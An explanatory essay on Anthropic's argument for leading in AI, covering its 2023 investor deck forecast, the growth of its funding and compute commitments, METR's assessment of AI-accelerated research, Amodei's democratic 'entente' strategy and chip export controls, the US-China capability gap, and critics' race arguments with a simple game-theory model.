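# Anthropic's Case for Leading in AI: The 2023 Investor Deck, the Democratic Entente and Their Critics

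## What did Anthropic tell investors in 2023, and how has the prediction held up?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), including the Claude family of language models. Its leaders argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that Anthropic, and democracies generally, should lead in building it. They made this case to investors in a fundraising deck that reached the press in April 2023, to the general public in an October 2024 essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to American policymakers in Amodei's January 2025 essay on export controls and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The deck includes a forecast with dates.

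Amodei had been vice-president of research at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, who had also worked at OpenAI. According to VentureBeat, nine other OpenAI employees left with them, reportedly because of differences over the company's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019.

The founders' reason for building what they feared depends on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips. *Core views on AI safety*, an essay Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, argued that safety researchers cannot do their work on smaller systems. The worst dangers may appear only near human-level ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge its own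 answers against written principles. Researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only people working with them could show it convincingly.

Another argument for leading is that it gives a company influence over its rivals. "Race to the top" is Anthropic's phrase for the hope that a careful company at the front can get other developers to compete on safety. The company adopts a demanding practice, customers and regulators come to expect it, and rivals copy it. At least one case fits this pattern. In the March 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within the following year. A company with mediocre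 models would have had much less influence.

Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that rapid progress might trigger competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the essay, found this unpersuasive. He argued that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a company that expects to resist them should explain at length how it will do so.

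### The deck

A month later the news site TechCrunch reported, from company documents it had obtained, that Anthropic was seeking as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model provisionally called Claude-Next, which was to be ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. Such models, the company wrote, "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". The forecast that drew most attention was that the companies behind the leading models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles of development.

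Anthropic estimated that Claude-Next would need on the order of 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and implied that it would use clusters with tens of thousands of chips. An Nvidia H100, then the leading training chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so one chip would need a little over 300 years. Ten thousand would need about 12 days at peak speed and perhaps a month in practice, since chips run well below their peak during training.

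That was expensive in 2023, but other rich companies could afford it. Readers objected at once that OpenAI had probably already done it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 5 × 10^25. TechCrunch's description of the planned model as several orders of magnitude larger than the biggest existing ones also looks wrong, because Google's Minerva had used about 3 × 10^24 in 2022. Anthropic may have drawn up the figures before GPT-4 came out, or the reporters may have misread them. Either way, the planned compute alone could hardly have produced a tenfold gain in capability over GPT-4.

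The public has seen the deck only through press reports, which don't make clear what surrounded the famous sentence, whether Anthropic offered a model of how the lead would become permanent or only asserted it, or whether "too far ahead" referred to capability, revenue or both. The deck was also a sales document. If the chance to catch up ends in 2026, an investor has to get in before then, so Anthropic had a reason to state the forecast strongly whatever its staff privately believed.

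The deck marks a shift in emphasis from the March essay. In the essay, Anthropic had argued that safety-minded researchers must not fall far behind the frontier. The deck's planned model, ten times as capable as anything in existence, would move the frontier. The two positions can be reconciled by assuming that rivals would get there at about the same time anyway, but critics who charge that the deck fed the race dispute this extra assumption.

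VentureBeat expected the news to shock people who still thought of Anthropic as a research organization, and linked it to a worry about "industrial capture", the control of AI by a handful of companies. As evidence against that worry, it noted that developers had just built a run of small, cheap models from LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers. It also noted that the leaders of the open-source company Hugging Face were arguing that the field owed its progress to openly published work. Some readers in the AI safety community were alarmed by the news, while others thought Anthropic was only keeping pace with OpenAI.

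### How a lead could lock in

A lead locks in when followers can no longer catch up. The reported passages of the deck don't explain how this would happen, but an explanation can be pieced together from Anthropic's other writing and its accounts.

A company with better models earns more and can buy more compute, a loop that Todd calls a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic's revenue began to cover its spending on compute and infrastructure only recently. It spent $2.51 on them for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Money from investors can speed up the loop. In *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026), Bloomberg reporters expected whichever company went public first to gain an immediate advantage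 in chips, data centres and talent.

More compute then produces better models. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. This alone would give the leader an ordinary industrial advantage that a well-funded rival can overcome.

Using the models in research could make the advantage permanent. If the leading laboratory's best model speeds up work on its successor, and the laboratory keeps that model to itself, it has a tool that its competitors cannot buy. Anthropic described such feedback loops in March 2023, when the evidence was mostly code models that made researchers more productive.

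Whether the loop locks in a lead depends on the difference in speed between leader and follower. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its models double the pace of its research, while the follower's pace stays the same. After a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap has grown from six months' worth to eighteen. Now suppose that both double their pace. The gap is still six months' worth of progress at the old pace, but the follower now covers that distance in three months. Acceleration that everyone shares brings the followers closer in calendar time. (Amodei later applied the lock-in argument to countries, where the same condition holds.)

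Several forces pull the other way:

- **Falling costs.** Developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of ability, and the follower gets there after the price has dropped. Todd expects fierce competition from open-source models to hold down what the leaders can charge, which weakens the flywheel where it starts.
- **Copying.** A rival can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known in the field as distillation. The more widely a leader sells its model, the more chances rivals have to do this.
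- **Staff who move.** Anthropic is itself the best example, since its founders carried what they had learned at OpenAI out of the door.
- **Rival capital.** Google and Microsoft can pay for frontier training from other businesses, and need no lead in AI revenue to stay in.

### From the deck to the 2026 prospectus

By April 2023 Anthropic had announced about $1 billion in funding: $124 million at its launch, then $580 million in a round that came mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed, and then $300 million from Google. The $5 billion in the deck was about five times that total. By Parekh's reading of its accounts, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, $110.8 billion of it in the first half of that year.

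Its valuation rose just as steeply. Anthropic announced funding rounds that valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time. OpenAI was last valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026, Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that it was expected to raise about $100 billion at a valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion. Parekh heard some investors talk of $1.5 to $1.7 trillion.

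Comparing the deck with the prospectus is not quite fair, because the deck was a private pitch meant to persuade, whereas securities law required the prospectus to list what could go wrong, which took Anthropic 94 pages.

The market Anthropic aims for has grown from a dozen industries to something like the whole economy. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report from before the filing that Anthropic would probably tell investors its market exceeds $30 trillion. Sales figures give that estimate some support. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, noted that half of the Fortune 500 pay the company $100,000 a year, and that those customers spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it.

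Anthropic no longer shows the confidence about competition that it had in 2023. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Fried describes as its investors, suppliers and competitors. Many customers pay by usage and have made no multi-year commitment. Anthropic also disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts suspect that much of this is distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's. If so, rivals may have paid Anthropic up to about $2 billion, out of roughly $33 billion in revenue for the period, for outputs that help them catch up.

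One idea from the deck does survive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or using Claude to build better versions of Claude, as the core of the business plan, and reports Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic offered investors a lead that nobody could overtake in 2023, but by 2026 it was describing much the same mechanism as something it needs to keep up.

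The filing also partly answers Matuschak's complaint about incentives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements limit what shareholders can demand, but Anthropic must still pay for its computing contracts. Tully counted $630 billion in such contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable, while Parekh and Mowshowitz put the total nearer $800 billion. To meet these commitments, the company has to keep selling frontier models regardless of who elects its board.

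### Scoring the prediction

Anthropic's forecast referred to "companies", in the plural, so several firms sharing the lead would not refute it. The forecast was about whether other firms could catch up in the cycles after the 2025/26 models, and those cycles have barely begun.

Most of what can be checked so far goes against the prediction. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at the frontier. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail by some months, a gap that is hard to describe as "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The ranking of the top companies also keeps changing. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and it overtook a rival that had once looked out of reach. It then took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, yet Mowshowitz judged that it had struggled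 that quarter relative to OpenAI. When Anthropic's coding product Claude Code became popular, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's Grok all followed with their own.

However, Anthropic's rise is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because it happened before the date when newcomers were supposed to be shut out and before the largest bills fell due. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised. A newcomer in 2027 would face contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which only a few companies and states can afford. The idea that newcomers will be shut out is much more plausible now than when $1 billion was enough to build a frontier model.

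The best evidence for Anthropic's prediction concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the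 catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic also said in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is clear only when one counts internal models that the public cannot use. Comparing only released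 models could therefore underestimate how far ahead the leaders are.

The study has a larger gap on the question of lock-in, because METR looked inside only one company. A doubling at Anthropic produces a growing lead only if its rivals are not doubling too, and the study cannot show whether they are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that it described the aim as protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic believes its competitors are close enough to use what they would learn.

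So the forecast remains unproven, and it looks wrong if it meant that the rest of the field should by now be far behind. The models of 2027 and 2028 will be the proper test. If a developer from outside the leading group of 2025/26 trains a model that matches the best of its day, the forecast fails. If the followers' lag grows over two successive generations even though they have money and chips, Anthropic was right, though perhaps a little early. The result would be harder to judge if a follower reached the front only by distilling the leaders' models, since it might always arrive second. Testing the forecast will also require figures for unreleased models, which only the companies can currently supply.

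## Why does Amodei want democracies to lead in AI, and does the reasoning hold?

The investor deck was about which companies would lead. In October 2024 Amodei made a similar argument about countries, in an essay on how good life could become if AI goes well. Most of the essay deals with medicine and poverty, but one section is about who should have the technology first.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no comparable reason to expect it to advance democracy or peace. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that outdoes leading human experts in most fields and can work on its own. Conflict has two sides, and AI can help both. It may help autocrats more, since they depend on propaganda and surveillance, which AI will probably make much more effective. He also recalls that US policymakers once expected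 free trade to liberalise China, which it did not. He concludes that democracies will have to act to tilt the outcome in their favour.

### The entente strategy

Amodei's "current guess" at how to do this is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

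The coalition then uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. At best, the result is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

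Amodei hopes AI would then favour democracy inside countries too. Democracies could counter foreign propaganda and supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. All of this depends on democracies already controlling the best systems.

The name comes from RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the US military. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei gives it as the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same plan. The physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the plan a suicide race, also links the term to Amodei and RAND. He adds in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Not all RAND researchers favour such a plan. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic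 Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the United States more resilient whatever course AI takes, and say explicitly that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race.

### DeepSeek and the arithmetic of catching up

Three months after the essay, the plan to deny rivals chips seemed to be failing. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model it built R1 on. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips abroad, had become even more important.

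Amodei began with scaling laws. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Developers also keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. An improvement that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the model that solves 40% of the tasks from $10 million to $5 million. He guessed that such improvements cut costs about fourfold a year. Companies then spend the savings on smarter models because those are so valuable, and total spending keeps rising. On this view, cheaper training does not reduce demand for chips.

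R1 also benefited from lucky timing. Developers had recently begun to teach models to reason step by step using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They were still spending little on this stage of training, and raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore match the leader cheaply for a while. Amodei expected this to end as spending on the stage rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

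Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier. If training costs fall fourfold a year, matching a year-old model should take about a quarter of the money. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, by a factor of two on the scaling curve in an estimate Amodei considered generous to V3, and that should halve the cost again. A training cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would therefore be normal progress.

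Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $48 million, DeepSeek's $6 million was exactly on trend. If it cost $30 million, the trend predicts $3.75 million, so DeepSeek spent more than expected. The two factors are Amodei's own estimates, and he was competing with DeepSeek. Still, the calculation refutes the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The $6 million also left out research and failed attempts, and DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. But the same trend helps any follower with a moderate number of chips.

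Amodei's case for controls therefore depends on the last stage of AI development. He forecast that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026–2027. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, and he thought China might then pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, making the world unipolar at least for a time. That lead might become durable if AI sped up AI research, the same feedback loop that could lock in a company's lead.

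Amodei added that the goal was to keep authoritarian states from military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits in science and medicine. It is hard to do both by restricting chips, since the same chips can train medical or military models. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice more bluntly, as one between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese.

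### The 2026 version

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, quantifies the goal as a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. In its hopeful scenario, American laboratories release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. The paper asks the US government to close loopholes in the chip controls, act against distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

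Safety is also central to Anthropic's argument. The company argues that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

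It cites evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. US government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are worrying, but they don't show that a close contest causes weak safeguards.

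A lead over China would also leave American companies competing with one another. In the hopeful scenario several of them are still at the frontier, so much of the pressure to move fast would remain unless they agreed to use the lead to slow down. A RAND model of the race points to a different remedy, suggesting that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the parties have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

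Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good, and expects an ongoing contest instead. Its paper isn't entirely consistent about this, since it also describes "a race for compute" and ends with the hope that democracies are "winning in 2028". The problem is also one of substance, because democracies in a contest without an end would have to defend a lead won in 2028 every year afterwards, and if self-improving AI made that lead permanent, the contest would have something very like a finish line.

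### Have the chip controls held?

In 2025 Amodei doubted that China could smuggle as many chips as it would need. He wrote that a country can hide $1 billion of economic activity but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move.

A year later Anthropic called China's evasion of the controls an open secret. In its largest example, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $20,000 a chip, the price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, those servers would have held at most 125,000 chips. That is a serious leak but far short of a million chips, so his narrow point about smuggling has held up so far.

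He did not discuss renting access to chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When the paper came out, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so these companies did not need to smuggle them.

The US government has since moved against this route, and the early results support Amodei's view that chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports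 that the new rules, along with OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, are delaying Z.AI's next flagship model. China's own chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Distillation gives a rival some of the benefit of American chips without needing to obtain them. In his 2025 essay, Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. By 2026, Anthropic was accusing Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

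Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between US and Chinese AI. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official calls it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the official's explanation being accepted. Reuters journalists also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation methods are growing more sophisticated, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

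### Has the gap with China widened?

Measured in months, the American lead over China has hardly changed. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

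The US and China look almost level in AI when the gap between them is measured in percentages. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between their top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). In *China narrows the AI gap with the US*, ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) report a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap shrank to 6% in June 2026, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

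These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so that test barely distinguished them. On an unpublished software test that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. In July 2026 it ranked third in the world for general ability, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that month that it scored 32.2% on tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. By September its ranking had slipped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), which quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

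A rough calculation from Amodei's own numbers suggests that tighter controls could produce the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, both countries share the gains, and the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, the follower matches the leader's current model after log R ÷ log 4 years. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which implies a lag of about 21 months. If China also doubled its compute every year, the lag would be about 14 months.

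The goal is therefore plausible on paper, but an eight-month lag corresponds to only a 2.5-fold disadvantage in compute. An 11-fold shortage would produce a much longer lag. Overseas chips and distillation may explain the difference, as Anthropic believes, but so may good Chinese engineering, which export controls cannot prevent. At the end of November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the new restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, roughly the lag CAISI had already estimated in the spring.

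### How close is the 2026–2027 forecast?

The forecast has a year left, and it looks much more plausible than it did when Amodei made it. Anthropic's own computing contracts show that he was right about the money. The Stanford report covered by Caixin Global found that models beat human baselines in science and coding. Mozilla, using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic also supports the forecast.

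Taken literally, "almost all things" includes physical work, and robots succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks in the Stanford report. The forecast could well come true on time for work that people do at a computer. In its May paper, Anthropic allowed slightly more time and expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028.

Other forecasters have predicted later dates. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that AI would match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Their standard is easier to meet than Amodei's and their date is later, though they published before the progress of 2026.

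The case for export controls depends heavily on when the decisive AI systems arrive, because the controls work by delaying China. If the systems arrive in 2027, a shortage of chips now could determine who has them first, but if they arrive in 2037, China has a decade to build its own chip industry and a strong incentive to do so.

### Would better models bring military dominance?

Anthropic expects that a government will be able to deploy a new AI capability in weeks rather than years. This is believable for hacking. Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

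Other military uses are developing more slowly. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to the Chinese translation published by Huxiu (2026), their energy use and slow responses have kept them from wide deployment. Drones and missiles also take longer to field because factories have to build them.

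Amodei concedes part of this in his description of the bipolar world. He thought China could win if both sides had equally good AI, because of its industry and its focus on military uses. Those strengths would also offset at least some of an American lead in models. Anthropic likewise says in its paper that faster adoption could make up for weaker models. It answers that better AI would also speed up research on chips, materials and biotechnology, so a lead in AI would spread to those fields. That may be right, but it would take time, and nobody has shown that 12 to 24 months is enough.

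Nuclear weapons are a harder problem because a nuclear-armed state can refuse the coalition's bargain even when it is weaker in every other respect. Neither of Amodei's essays explains how AI would change that. A state that expects to face a far superior opponent in two years also has a reason to act before then. Frelinger and Mueller worry that AI could lead to aggression and escalation, and they would put avoiding disaster along the way ahead of reaching advanced AI first. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debates whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI exists or in the race itself, and the entente strategy has to get through both.

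### Would the coalition stay democratic and united?

Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacked Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It complained that he explains how terrible AI's powers are, then proposes to hand them to the US military under a president the magazine considers an imperialist. The language is heated, but Amodei's own premise supports the objection, because if AI makes surveillance and propaganda much cheaper, it does so for elected governments too.

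Amodei does address the health of democracies. He suggests that AI could make courts more impartial, watch for rights violations and help people claim the benefits they are owed, though he admits that these ideas are vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian. A defender of his strategy could also argue that voters and judges can still restrain an American president, while nobody outside the Communist Party can restrain China's leaders. That is a good reply about the two governments today, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because the strategy would give the winning governments tools that could weaken those restraints.

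The coalition's unity is a separate problem. The 2024 essay described a coalition of democracies, but in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 every leading laboratory is American. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands supply essential parts of the chip industry, but the paper says little about how much influence they would have over the models.

Other countries can also use Chinese models. The think tank's report, in Huxiu's translation, found them selling for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use them widely, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. A government that can download a good enough model has little reason to accept political conditions for a better one. Amodei's offer would be far more tempting if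 American models were two years ahead, as Anthropic hopes, instead of about eight months.

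## Do Anthropic's forecasts and race arguments speed up the race?

Critics make two complaints about Anthropic's case for leading, and a person could accept one and reject the other. The first is that it doesn't matter who wins the race if nobody can control the AI at the end of it. The second is that telling investors and governments that the decisive years are close makes everyone move faster, whatever Anthropic intends.

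### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark's essay on the "entente delusion", *The Hopium Wars*, came out in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. Tegmark reads the phrase "scaling quickly" in Amodei's plan as jargon for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that if the West does this, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both sides would lose massively as soon as either one finished.

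The argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark thought this highly likely. He wrote that companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, rather than not to want harmful things. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, tools and other programs, and considered research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. Amodei agrees that powerful AI could escape control, so the two differ mainly over how likely that is.

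Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Each country would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and allow every tool that meets them. Developers would have to quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do, and AGI would stay off the market until someone could show that it was controllable. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, without a treaty, and would later press other countries to follow.

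On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, a commenter writing as Noosphere89 thought the real disagreement was over which disaster is more likely. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25% and guessed that he thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely, perhaps 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Tegmark answered that even someone with those beliefs would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that the US and China could keep developing controllable tools and deter each other as they do today.

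Others objected that "tool AI" is loosely defined. If it means AI that people can control, the proposal permits whatever is safe, and regulators still have to work out what that includes. A program that predicts protein structures plainly qualifies. But nobody knows how to produce the guarantee Tegmark wants for a general assistant that writes code and runs errands, which is what customers want to buy. Another commenter thought that even if all large training runs stopped, better algorithms would make dangerous systems possible in small data centres, and eventually on home computers, within about ten years. Enforcing the standards would then take more and more surveillance.

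### A two-player example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. The outcome is worth 1 to a country if it leads, 0.2 if its rival leads, 0.8 if both hold back and 0 if humanity loses control. If at least one races, humanity loses control with probability p. If both race, each has an even chance of leading.

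| What happens | Value to one country | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only this country races | 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Only the rival races | 0.2 × (1 − p) | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 − p) | 0.54 | 0.42 |

When p is 0.1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and get 0.54 each, although each would get 0.80 if both held back. When p is 0.3, a country whose rival holds back does better to hold back too, getting 0.80 instead of 0.70. Restraint is then stable if each side trusts the other. Without trust both will still race, because a country whose rival races gets 0.42 by racing too and only 0.14 by holding back. The threshold is p = 0.2, where racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint.

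That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be for the rival to lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point with a very similar game. But the threshold does depend on how bad it would be to lose control. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint can be stable once the risk passes 10%. According to the essay, Amodei has publicly put the risk at 10% or more, so his estimate may already be high enough for a stable agreement.

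The amount of trust needed falls as p rises. In the example, a country should hold back at p = 0.3 if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will. At p = 0.5, 40% is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same logic to argue that inspectors would not need to catch every violation. It starts from the racers' own premise that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, losing control of the AI would be catastrophic, and even success would give a few people enough power to threaten democracy at home. Because the race is so dangerous, holding back is worthwhile even if a country is quite unsure that its rival will do the same.

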